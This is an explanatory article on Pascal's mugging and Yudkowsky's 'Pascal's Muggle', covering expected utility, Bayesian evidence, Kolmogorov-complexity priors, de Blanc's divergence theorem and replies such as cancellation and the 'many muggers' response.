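# Pascal's mugging and the "Pascal's Muggle" argument about tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

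## What is Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum, usually five dollars, and promises an enormous but finite amount of good in return, with no evidence that he can deliver it. Nearly everyone would refuse. Yet the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, seems to favour paying, because the stranger can promise a payoff large enough to outweigh any ordinary doubt about his story.

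Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, posed the puzzle in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it as a dialogue for an academic journal in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky examined the tempting reply that the chance of one person affecting so many lives must shrink roughly in proportion to the number of lives. He found that anyone who sincerely gives this reply seems unable to believe the stranger afterwards, whatever he does to prove himself. "Muggle" is the Harry Potter novels' word for a person without magic.

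### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives an example. Suppose you value money at exactly its face value, and for one dollar you can play a game that is equally likely to return three dollars or nothing. The game is worth 3 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1.5, so paying to play has an expected utility of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Not playing has an expected utility of 0. On the standard theory, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, so you should play.

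Under this rule, a large enough finite prize can make up for any probability above zero. A $1 bet with a one-in-a-million chance of winning is a good bet if the prize is more than $1 million. If the chance is one in a trillion, the prize has to be more than $1 trillion. This reasoning assumes that utility keeps growing in proportion to the prize. With money it doesn't, since a second million dollars changes a person's life less than the first. This is one reason to describe the puzzle in terms of lives, because it is much harder to argue that the millionth person you save matters less than the first.

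### Evidence, in odds and bits

How far to believe the stranger depends on the evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

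A bag holds one two-headed coin and 1,023 fair ones, and you draw a coin without looking. The odds that you hold the two-headed coin are 1 to 1,023. You then toss the coin. The two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin lands heads with probability one half, so each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 and doubles the odds. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds by 1,024, making them about even. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is called one bit, and n bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power n.

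Twenty bits of evidence therefore multiply the odds by 1,048,576. Yudkowsky points out that evidence this strong is easy to get. If you toss a fair coin twenty times and write down the order of heads and tails, that exact sequence had a probability of about one in a million beforehand. You are still right to believe it occurred, because what you saw is more than a million times as probable if the coin fell that way as if it did not. So a low prior probability doesn't rule out belief, as long as the evidence can be strong enough to offset it.

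### Numbers that are short to write

The numbers in the puzzle need a special notation, which comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow stands for ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑5 is five 3s multiplied together, or 243. Two arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is a tower of three 3s, evaluated from the top down. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation in the same way.

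| Expression | First step | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3↑↑3 | 3↑(3↑3) = 3↑27 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3↑↑4 | 3↑7,625,597,484,987 | a number with about 3.6 trillion digits |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑(3↑↑3) | a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes |

For comparison, the observable universe holds around 10^80 atoms. A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. The tower of 3s exceeds a googolplex at its fifth level, and 3↑↑↑3 has more than seven trillion levels above that.

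Adding a fourth arrow gives 3↑↑↑↑3, a far larger number that is hard to picture but that anyone can say in one breath. It appears in a list that begins with 3, where each new entry is a tower of 3s whose height is the previous entry. The second entry is 7,625,597,484,987, the third is 3↑↑↑3, and entry number 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑↑↑3.

### The stranger's offer

In Yudkowsky's original scenario, the stranger threatens to use his "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The phrase refers to the film The Matrix, in which people live inside a computer simulation without knowing it. For the threat to be real, our world must be such a simulation, the universe outside it must have room for computations of almost any size, and this particular man must be in touch with whoever runs them.

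All that is very improbable, and Yudkowsky invites the reader to make it as improbable as they like. The probability could be a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this fraction still gives, for every practical purpose, 3↑↑↑↑3. Even 3↑↑4, a far smaller number, has 3.6 trillion digits. A Bible's length of zeros is a few million, so multiplying 3↑↑4 by the fraction would remove only about one digit in a million.

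Yudkowsky asked what would happen to an AI that reasoned by some workable version of Solomonoff induction, a formal ideal of learning in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program for it. A person would dismiss the mugger's claim as ridiculous, but an AI that simply acts on the result of its calculation has no separate sense of the ridiculous to overrule it, so the claim could outweigh everything else the system was meant to care about. Yudkowsky had no solution. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he could not state the principle that made him refuse.

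In the 2013 essay, the stranger is a "Matrix Lord" who makes an offer instead of a threat. For five dollars, he will save 3↑↑↑↑3 people in his simulations and let them live long and happy lives. This removes any reason for refusing that applies only to extortion. Yudkowsky also lowers the number to a googolplex, because he had found that readers treated the arrow notation as if it meant something like a billion.

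The argument for paying runs as follows:

1. Saving N equally good lives is worth N times as much as saving one, however large N is. This is the assumption of linear utility.
2. The probability that paying will save the N lives is small, but not so small that multiplying it by N leaves less than five dollars' worth of good.
3. One ought to do whatever has the highest expected utility.
4. So one ought to pay.

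The second premise is easier to judge with symbols. Let p be the probability that your payment makes the difference, v the value of one life, and c the value to you of five dollars. Paying has the higher expected value when p × N × v is greater than c. Suppose five dollars is worth a millionth of a life. Then p only has to exceed 1/(1,000,000 × N). If N is a googolplex, refusing is the better choice only if p is below one in a million googolplexes. The story is strange, but its strangeness does not obviously make it that improbable.

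The price hardly matters either. If the stranger asks for a house worth half a million dollars, the required probability rises by a factor of a hundred thousand, which is negligible compared with a googolplex. Someone who accepts the argument at five dollars would also have to give the house to the first person who made the same argument for it.

### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom reaches the same conclusion with much smaller numbers. In his version, a mugger stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun. He offers to come to Pascal's house tomorrow with ten times the money in his wallet if Pascal hands the wallet over now. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the amount in the wallet.

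The wallet holds 10 livres. At one chance in 1,000, a promise of 20,000 livres would be worth 20, twice what the wallet holds. But Pascal says he gave those odds for a promise of 100 livres, and he rates the chance of seeing 20,000 much lower because he doubts that the man has that much money. His credence, meaning the probability he gives the claim, falls as the promised amount grows, so he refuses the deal.

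The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can produce any finite amount of money or utility. Pascal accepts every assumption the argument needs. He measures utility in happy days, considers 2,000 of them exactly twice as good as 1,000, has no upper limit on his utility, and rejects both risk aversion and any discount for time. He assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion (1 in 10^15) to the claim that the man has magical powers. When the mugger asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he might make that night, however extravagant, Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion.

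Pascal and the mugger both value the wallet at one happy day, or 1 util. At one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger delivers, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth 1 util to Pascal, the same as the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which at those odds are worth 100 utils. Subtracting the wallet leaves a surplus of 99, or "nearly 100 Utils". Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

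The mugger wins because of the order in which he asks his questions. In the first negotiation, Pascal heard about the 20,000 livres before he had to give a probability, so he could lower his credence to offset the size of the payoff. In the second, he gives a single credence that the mugger would keep any promise, whatever its size, and hears the figure only afterwards. A man who would keep any promise would keep a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days, so Pascal cannot coherently give the general claim one chance in 10 quadrillion and the particular claim less. If his credence in the general claim is p, his credence in a particular promise cannot fall below p, and any promise of more than 1/p days has an expected value greater than the one day he would give up.

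Pascal could have refused if his credence fell towards zero as the promises grew, fast enough that credence times payoff never exceeded the price. But then nothing the Operator did could ever persuade him that the Operator keeps all his promises. That general claim can be no more probable than the least probable claim that he keeps a particular promise. If the probabilities of the particular claims approach zero, the general claim must have a probability of exactly zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Pascal's only other option is to treat the size of the offer, once he hears it, as evidence that the man is lying.

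Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's figures were too small to show the real difficulty. Bostrom's mugger promises only 10^18, and Yudkowsky would put the chance that a random person is a Matrix Lord below one in 10^18. This is a fair objection to the figure, but the mugger could ask for the lower credence and promise a larger payoff. Yudkowsky's own mugger names his number at the start, without first getting his victim to concede a probability, so he has to rely on the number being too large for any reasonable doubt to offset.

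### The difference from Pascal's Wager

The name comes from an argument in Blaise Pascal's *Pensées* for believing in God, or at least for trying to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. Let p be the probability that God exists and f the utility of wagering for God if God does not exist. The expected utility of wagering for God is then ∞ × p + f × (1 − p), which is infinite, while the expected utility of wagering against God is finite. This holds whether p is a half or one in a trillion, as long as p is positive and not infinitesimal.

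Critics of Pascal's Wager can attack its infinite payoff. Some hold that infinite utility makes no sense, or that a human being could enjoy an infinite reward only finitely. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite". The mugging only requires multiplying a probability by a finite payoff. The size of the probability therefore affects the result, which is why so much of the later argument is about how small a probability can reasonably be. Finite payoffs also undermine the reply that rival gods might offer equally infinite rewards, which seem to cancel. With finite payoffs, even a tiny imbalance between opposite possibilities leaves an enormous remainder.

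### How the name spread

The phrase soon spread beyond decision theory. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell offered a solution to the mugging in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, a post mainly about how to compare charities. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews applied the name to efforts to prevent human extinction, after a weekend of talks about charity at Google. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Matt Ball, 2021) reprints passages in which Matthews recalls hearing that even a minute reduction in the risk from AI does more good than fighting poverty, because 10^52 future people may depend on it. He answered that one could defend just about anything that way, and imagined a wizard asking for ten dollars. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander's reply to Matthews on Slate Star Codex, quotes Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 lives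 of a hundred years each, if humanity learns both to travel between solar systems and to emulate brains in computers.

Others use the name for arguments that don't involve a tiny probability. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen moves from discussing the mugger to discussing people who believe that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon. They may be badly wrong, but they aren't appealing to a remote chance of disaster, since they think it is inevitable.

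Yudkowsky (2009) had complained of this habit in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, before he wrote about the Muggle. His example is cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope of reviving them later. Someone says that it might bring a thousand more years of life, and someone else replies that this is just Pascal's Wager. He reconstructs the reasoning behind the reply as follows: the payoff is large, so the argument would hold even if the probability were tiny; therefore the probability is tiny; therefore why bother? The middle step is a mistake, because whether an argument would hold at a tiny probability tells you nothing about what the probability is. On his account, the Wager fails because its probability is minute and equally minute probabilities promise the opposite reward for the same act, not because its payoff is large. By 2013 he regretted having invented the term "Pascal's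 mugging", because people were using it for high-stakes appeals that made them feel mugged, whatever the probability.

The probabilities that people now give for an AI catastrophe are not tiny. Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton finds this "not unreasonable". Ball rejects the whole framing, which he thinks the industry has imposed. Ozy Brennan, in Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, is much less alarmed than Hubinger and would say perhaps 1 per cent, but points out that this is about the share of Americans who are in prison, and that people reason about such chances all the time. They do not routinely reason about chances like one in a sextillion (10^21).

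However, Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that high odds of disaster do not settle the question. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. Hell has a probability of one half, but the offer is still a mugging because the chance that the stranger can affect the toss is negligible. The relevant probability is that of making a difference, which is the p in the second premise above.

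Some appeals about AI pass that test if one grants their figures. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reckons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. One may doubt that they could, but one in a thousand is an ordinary probability, and the estimate counts only people now alive. If a thousand mathematicians shared the credit equally, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, notes that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights, yet people admire the pilots who train for it and don't think them dupes.

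Yudkowsky limits Pascal's mugging to payoffs that are at least doubly exponential, such as a googolplex. He excludes quantities on the scale of the visible universe, up to about 10^80. This limit does not fully answer Matthews's complaint. With 10^52 lives at stake, a one in 10^40 chance of saving them is still worth a trillion lives in expectation, so a strict maximiser would have to pursue it. Yudkowsky replies that nobody in our position needs to pursue such small chances, because people who live before the galaxy's whole future has been decided should expect to find many ways to affect it with moderate probability.

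## Why does favouring simple hypotheses not stop the mugger?

Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simpler explanations, counts against the mugger's story, because a hypothesis should lose probability for each thing it has to assume and his story assumes a great deal. When theorists express this penalty mathematically, it is enough to offset some very large promises. It is not enough to offset the ones in the puzzle, because a few symbols can specify a number far larger than the penalty for writing them down.

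### Measuring simplicity in bits

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines as

K(x) = the smallest length of p for which U(p) = x

Here x is the thing described, such as a number or a string of digits, p is a program, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. K(x) is therefore the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of 32 repetitions of "01" has a short program that does little more than repeat "01". A record of 64 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

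The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, whatever x is. Any universal computer can imitate any other when given a translation program, and the constant is the length of that program.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to build a prior. If you choose each bit of a program by tossing a fair coin, you will produce a particular n-bit program with probability 2^−n. Several programs may output x, but the shortest contribute most, so the probability of getting x is roughly 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis this weight, so each extra bit the hypothesis needs halves it. For the weights to sum to no more than 1, no complete program may be the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 obey this rule, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 sum to 1.

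Nobody can compute K in general, because a shorter program that has run for a century might still finish and print x. But the length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), and the mugger needs only an upper limit.

This prior is worth taking seriously. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls it "a rigorous form of Occam's razor" and gives as its main guarantee that, up to a constant factor, it assigns every object at least as much probability as any computable distribution does. If the true frequencies follow some computable distribution, a reasoner who starts from this prior underrates nothing by more than that factor.

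### A googol lives, and a googolplex

Yudkowsky thinks the penalty for complexity might be enough to offset a promise of a googol lives. "Matrix Lord" is short in English, but the program it describes could be long, just as a program that simulated Thor's whole mind would be longer than one that computed Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. *Pascal's Muggle* explains that the mugger's program might have to include the laws of the universe above ours and the state of mind that leads him to make his offer. One in a googol is about 2^−332, so if the program takes more than 332 bits, paying saves less than about one life in expectation.

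If five dollars is worth a millionth of a life, the mugger's story must take another 20 bits to specify, or about 352 in all, to justify refusing. That is 44 characters of ordinary computer text, which is very little space to specify a universe and a mind. If the story takes 1,000 bits, its probability is about 10^−301 and the offer is worth 10^−201 of a life.

The 10^18 happy days in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* are even easier to deal with. Since 10^18 is about 2^60, the offer is worth less in expectation than the one happy day in Pascal's wallet if the mugger's story takes more than 60 bits to describe. Yudkowsky therefore thought the figure too small. He says the payoff must involve at least two exponentiations for the prior itself to cause the trouble, because the complexity penalty already amounts to one.

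In decimal notation, each digit of the payoff takes about 3.3 bits to specify. Adding a digit multiplies the payoff by ten, but the extra 3.3 bits divide the probability by ten, so the mugger gains nothing. If he adds the digit to an exponent instead, going from 10^100 to 10^1000, the few extra bits again divide the probability by about ten, but the payoff is multiplied by 10^900.

The mugger's story would need more than 3 × 10^100 bits to offset a googolplex lives. At one bit per atom, even 10^100 bits would fill 10^20 observable universes. His story needs far fewer bits because his number is easy to specify.

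John Tromp's *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (2026) gives examples of short programs that produce enormous numbers. The Linux calculator bc accepts the expression 9^9^9^99, which takes eight characters, or 64 bits, and represents a number far above a googolplex. Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed list of rules, can reach larger numbers even though they have no built-in arithmetic. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that a contributor known as mxdys found a six-rule machine that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before halting. That number is a tower of 2s with 2↑↑65,536 levels, whereas 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s with only 7.6 trillion levels. Tromp can encode any six-rule machine in 60 bits. In the lambda calculus, a bare language of functions, a 49-bit program outputs a number larger than Graham's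 number, whose construction starts with 3↑↑↑↑3 and takes 63 more steps.

| Payoff exceeded | Program | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a googolplex | calculator expression | 64 bits | 1 in 2 × 10^19 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | six-rule Turing machine, counting its steps | 60 bits | 1 in 10^18 |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | lambda-calculus program | 49 bits | 1 in 6 × 10^14 |

The three lengths come from different languages, which is why the largest number has the shortest program. The choice of language makes little difference to the argument. The smallest known Turing machine that passes Graham's number takes 168 bits, and even that reduces the prior probability by a factor of only about 4 × 10^50.

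If describing the machinery of the Matrix takes a million bits and describing the number takes another hundred, the probability is around 10^−301,000. Multiplying a googolplex by that probability only reduces the exponent from a googol to a googol minus 301,000.

Splitting the mugger's story into stages doesn't stop the mugger either. In the discussion of the online essay *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, one participant splits the story into five unlikely stages, from an outer universe that permits unlimited computers to the threat itself. The probabilities of the stages multiply, but if each were one in a googol, the product would be 10^−500, which is still far larger than one in a googolplex.

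The Solomonoff prior penalises programs for their length but not for their running time or memory. In his original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky asked whether it should penalise those too. Hutter describes Leonid Levin's version of complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This divides a hypothesis's prior weight by its running time. Simulating N people takes at least N steps, so the division would cancel the N in the payoff and the mugger's argument would fail. Yudkowsky called this kind of penalty a hack and doubted that it was true. Simulating small lights on a backdrop takes far less computation than simulating real galaxies, so anyone who adopted the penalty would have to conclude that the galaxies we see are probably lights on a backdrop.

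### Expected utility without a mugger

The problem arises even if no one makes an offer. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* points out that a prior that gives the mugger's claim enough probability to make you pay should also make you give money to strangers who never asked for any. One possible hypothesis is that handing five dollars to this passer-by saves 3↑↑4 people, and another is that scratching your ear does.

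Suppose a hypothesis of this kind takes 100 bits when the number is 3↑↑4, so its weight is about 10^−30. Multiplying 3↑↑4 by this weight removes only 30 of its 3.6 trillion digits. Changing the 4 to a 5 adds at most a few bits, but the number of digits in 3↑↑5 itself has 3.6 trillion digits. The term for 3↑↑6 is far larger than the term for 3↑↑5, and the series continues without end.

The expected utility of an act is the sum of all these terms. An infinite sum has a value only if its running total approaches a fixed number, which requires the terms to shrink towards zero. These terms grow, and some are negative because some hypotheses involve enormous harms. With terms of 10, −100, 1,000 and −10,000, for example, the running totals are 10, −90, 910 and −9,090, so the total changes sign with each new term. The same thing happens whether you pay, refuse or do anything else. No act has an expected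 utility, so you can't choose between acts by maximising it. Yudkowsky regards this as a worse problem than losing five dollars to the mugger, and he regretted not making clear in 2007 that the puzzle came from it.

Considering only a finite list of hypotheses would make the total finite, but the largest payoff on the list would determine the answer, so your choice would depend on where you happened to end the list.

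The same prior works well for prediction. To predict whether a coin will land heads, you multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gives to heads, then add up the results. Those probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, so once you have counted the hypotheses that hold 99.9 per cent of the weight, the rest can change your answer by at most 0.001. Hutter notes that these predictions converge rapidly on the truth for any sequence that a program can generate. Utility may have no such limit, so the hypotheses that hold the last 0.1 per cent of the weight can affect expected utility more than all the others combined.

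### De Blanc's theorem

These examples leave open whether some cleverer prior over programs might avoid the problem. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed a variant of it with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that a wide class of priors cannot. The agent that de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, describes faces an environment that turns inputs into outputs, all of them whole numbers. An input stands for an act and an output for its result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and wants the expected utility of one that it has not tried, called k. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

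1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
2. The probabilities do not shrink too fast. If you number all programs in a list, some computable function of a program's number gives a positive lower limit on the probability of the hypothesis that the program expresses.
3. Utility depends on the output and has no limit, and its absolute size is always at least that of some computable function that also has no limit.

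The expected utility of k then does not converge, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The Solomonoff prior meets the second assumption because any known program for a hypothesis gives a lower limit on its probability, 2 to the minus the program's length, even though the length of the shortest program can't be computed.

The proof relies on a function similar to the busy beaver numbers. The busy beaver number for n is the largest number of steps that any halting n-rule Turing machine takes. The first five are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and the machine that mxdys found shows that the sixth is above 2↑↑↑5. De Blanc defines his function, B(n), as the largest output that any program up to number n in the list gives on the input k. The argument then has three steps.

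First, B outgrows every computable function, in the sense that B(n) is larger at infinitely many values of n. Suppose instead that some computable function stayed above B from a certain point on. Adding a constant to it would give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. By the recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in the list, so some program, number m, outputs F(m). But B(m) is at least as large as the output of program m, so it is at least F(m), which contradicts F being above B everywhere.

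Second, each of these huge outputs yields a hypothesis about the environment. For example, the hypothesis built from the program that outputs B(n) repeats the known results for every input the agent has tried. For any other input, it runs the program and returns the first outcome whose utility it can show to be at least B(n) in absolute value. This hypothesis fits all the data, so the agent must give it a positive probability.

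Third, the second assumption keeps that probability above 1/q(n), for some computable function q. By the first step, B(n) is at least q(n) infinitely often, and whenever it is, the utility times the probability is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

More experience would not help the agent, because the second step works for any finite set of results. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the theorem to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and that compares whole policies. If the agent's utility has no upper limit that a computation could reveal, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If the same is true of the lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

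Both proofs assume that utility depends only on what the agent observes. In the later paper, de Blanc calls this perhaps his most philosophically questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perceptions of family and friends instead of the people themselves. Because of this assumption, the theorem does not strictly cover the mugging, where the person who pays the Matrix Lord never observes the people saved in another simulation. Yudkowsky links to the 2007 paper as "similar-but-different". If utility can depend on unseen things, whether expected utility converges depends on the utility function. It diverges for a function that simply counts the lives in whatever world a program describes, and the terms for 3↑↑4, 3↑↑5 and so on are enough to show this.

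An agent could also escape the theorem by having an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, which has no upper limit but gives every policy a finite expected utility. Few people want their experiences to be as complex as possible, so the example is mainly of theoretical interest. The agent could instead refuse to consider some computable environments, but it would risk giving zero probability to the one it is in. A prior that penalised hypotheses for the size of their impact as well as their complexity would violate the second assumption, and a ceiling on utility would violate the third.

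### Must a probability fall faster than 1/N?

Some critics think that ordinary probability theory already rules the mugger out. Let f(N) be the prior probability that paying saves exactly N people. Only one value of N can be right, so the values of f sum to at most 1. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* adds that f should reasonably fall as N rises. The N values from f(1) to f(N) are then each at least as large as f(N), so N × f(N) cannot exceed 1. On this reasoning, the prior probability of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives is below 1/3↑↑↑3. Hearing the mugger's claim would multiply that probability by a few billion at most, even if he were the only person in the world who had thought of this trick. If f falls steeply enough, the expected number of lives saved would still be small.

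The argument depends on the assumption that f always falls, but probabilities can sum to 1 without always falling. For example, the probability could be 1/2 for one person, 1/4 for a thousand people, 1/8 for a million, 1/16 for a billion and so on, with zero for every number in between. These probabilities sum to 1, but multiplying each by its number of people gives 0.5, 250, 125,000 and 62.5 million, and the products keep rising.

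The Solomonoff prior has a less extreme version of this shape. The mathematician Yuri Manin points out in *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse* (2013) that most large numbers n get a weight slightly less than 1/n, because a typical number has no description much shorter than its digits. Numbers with short descriptions, such as a thousand, a million and a billion, produce "sharp local peaks" in the graph. The number 3↑↑↑3 is another peak. If a 100-bit program prints it, its weight is at least 2^−100, or about one in 10^30. At most 2^100 numbers can have a weight that large, because the weights can't total more than 1, but they need not be the first 2^100 numbers.

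*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* concedes that a complexity prior does not fall steadily as the number of victims grows, and treats this as a reason not to use one here. Under such a prior, the mugger can sometimes make his claim more credible by adding one more person to it, which looks odd. In the discussion after the essay, someone asks whether a big business is more likely to sell for $1,000,000,000 or for $945,234,567. The reply is that a round price reflects rounding, and that the business's actual value is no more likely to be round than not. By the same reasoning, a count of real victims would look random, while an invented one would probably be round.

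This is a reasonable point about populations that arise naturally, but a Matrix Lord who can create as many people as he likes also has to pick a number, and 3↑↑↑3 is as convenient for him as it is for a liar. The peaks also don't depend on roundness. Hutter lists the general rule that, apart from a constant, the output of a computation is no more complex than its input and the computation combined. Suppose that 1,000 bits fix the laws and starting state of a finite universe, and that a short program counts its inhabitants. Together they describe the population size in not much over 1,000 bits, however large it is and however random its digits look, so the number is a peak even if nobody would ever think of saying it.

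*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* tries to apply the penalty to the world instead of the number, arguing that a finite world large enough to hold n people should have a prior of at most about 1/n. That might seem right if each inhabitant had to be specified separately, but a short program can produce endless variety. The digits of π look patternless, yet, as Manin notes, a program can compute any digit you ask for. If the details of a world really are random, each exact version of it has a tiny probability, but there are correspondingly many versions, and their combined probability need not fall as n grows.

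Even a prior that falls steadily is not enough. According to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the weight of a number n under the universal prior is never less than a constant times 1/(n log² n). If you smooth away the peaks and keep only this floor, the sum is finite, so with a suitable constant the weights form a legitimate prior. But multiplying each 1/(n log² n) term by n gives 1/log² n, which has an infinite sum, so expected utility still fails to converge.

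Someone with this smooth prior could turn down a promise of exactly a googolplex lives, because the number of lives multiplied by its probability is only about 10^−201. But the mugger can promise *at least* a googolplex. The probability that the number is N or more falls only as 1/log N, which for a googolplex is roughly one in a googol. A googolplex divided by a googol is still practically a googolplex. To defeat this promise, f would have to fall faster than 1/N², but probabilities can sum to 1 without f falling that fast.

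## Can lies, incentives or opposite outcomes offset the promise?

If ordinary priors don't make the promise negligible, other considerations might offset it. The stranger could do the opposite of what he says, he has an obvious motive to lie, and paying him would encourage others to try the same trick. These replies don't require his story to have a probability as low as one in a googolplex.

### Opposite outcomes

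The first reply comes from the debate over Pascal's Wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Diderot's 1746 remark that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". It also describes how easily James Cargile multiplied the gods in 1966 by imagining, for each real number x, a god who likes contemplating x more than anything else. But the rewards cancel only if some god reverses them. One candidate is Martin's "perverse master", which the encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes as a god who might punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't.

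If the mugger is a Matrix Lord who can save a googolplex people, he can presumably also kill that many. If paying him is as likely to cause the deaths as the rescue, the two possibilities cancel and you should keep your five dollars.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, proposed that opposite outcomes could offset the promise. One pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might conceivably cause vast suffering in a world that is simulating ours. Nobody avoids typing it, because nothing links those letters to causing suffering any more than to preventing it. Yudkowsky answered that the two hypotheses still differ, so an AI that calculated their probabilities without trying to make them equal would have no reason to get exactly the same number for both.

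*Pascal's Muggle* adds that equal priors would not be enough, because the mugger's promise to save people is evidence. For a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives, the priors would have to match to about the log(3↑↑↑3) decimal place, and the mugger's words would have to be equally probable under both hypotheses to the same precision.

Suppose that before the stranger speaks, you think there is a probability of 10^−40 that he would save a googolplex people if you paid, and exactly the same probability that he would kill a googolplex people. He then says that he will save them. Let this statement be more probable if he is a rescuer than if he is a killer, but only by one part in ten billion. The first probability now exceeds the second by 10^−40 × 10^−10 = 10^−50. The expected gain from paying is

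10^−50 × 10^(10^100) = 10^(10^100 − 50) lives.

If five dollars is worth a millionth of a life and the stake is a googolplex lives, refusing is right only if the two probabilities differ by less than 10^−(10^100 + 6), so they must agree to about a googol decimal places. The number 3↑↑↑3 is an exponential tower of 3s, and for that many lives the number of decimal places is roughly the same tower with one 3 removed.

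One reader objected that Yudkowsky had arbitrarily assumed the difference favoured paying. Yudkowsky replied that a negative difference causes the same problem. If the stranger's words made him slightly more likely to be a killer, you would be right to refuse. But you would also have to give up your job and house if that made him any less likely ever to get five dollars from you.

Another reader imagined a mugger who had robbed you several times over small matters and had always kept his word. Someone objected that if this man claimed power over the Matrix, he would be far more likely to have a brain disease than to have that power. That is true, but it would lower both the probability that paying him leads to the rescue and the probability that it leads to the opposite outcome. The two would still not be equal, because his record of honesty would favour the rescue.

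### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a version of cancellation that they call the "many muggers" response. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger reminds Pascal that expected utility theory also requires him to consider what might happen if he refuses. One of the mugger's companions, for example, might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. The mugger protests that he has at least given his word, but Pascal replies that the companion's gift seems no less likely to him than the mugger's.

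Hiller and Hasan explain the trick using salience. They call a possibility decision-theoretically salient once a person has included it in the calculation. The mugger makes the remote rewards for paying salient and leaves out the remote rewards for refusing. Hiller and Hasan claim that each unlikely outcome on one side has a counterpart on the other with the same probability and value, so Pascal can ignore both sets. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he takes it home, but as far as anyone can tell, it is just as likely to land in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it.

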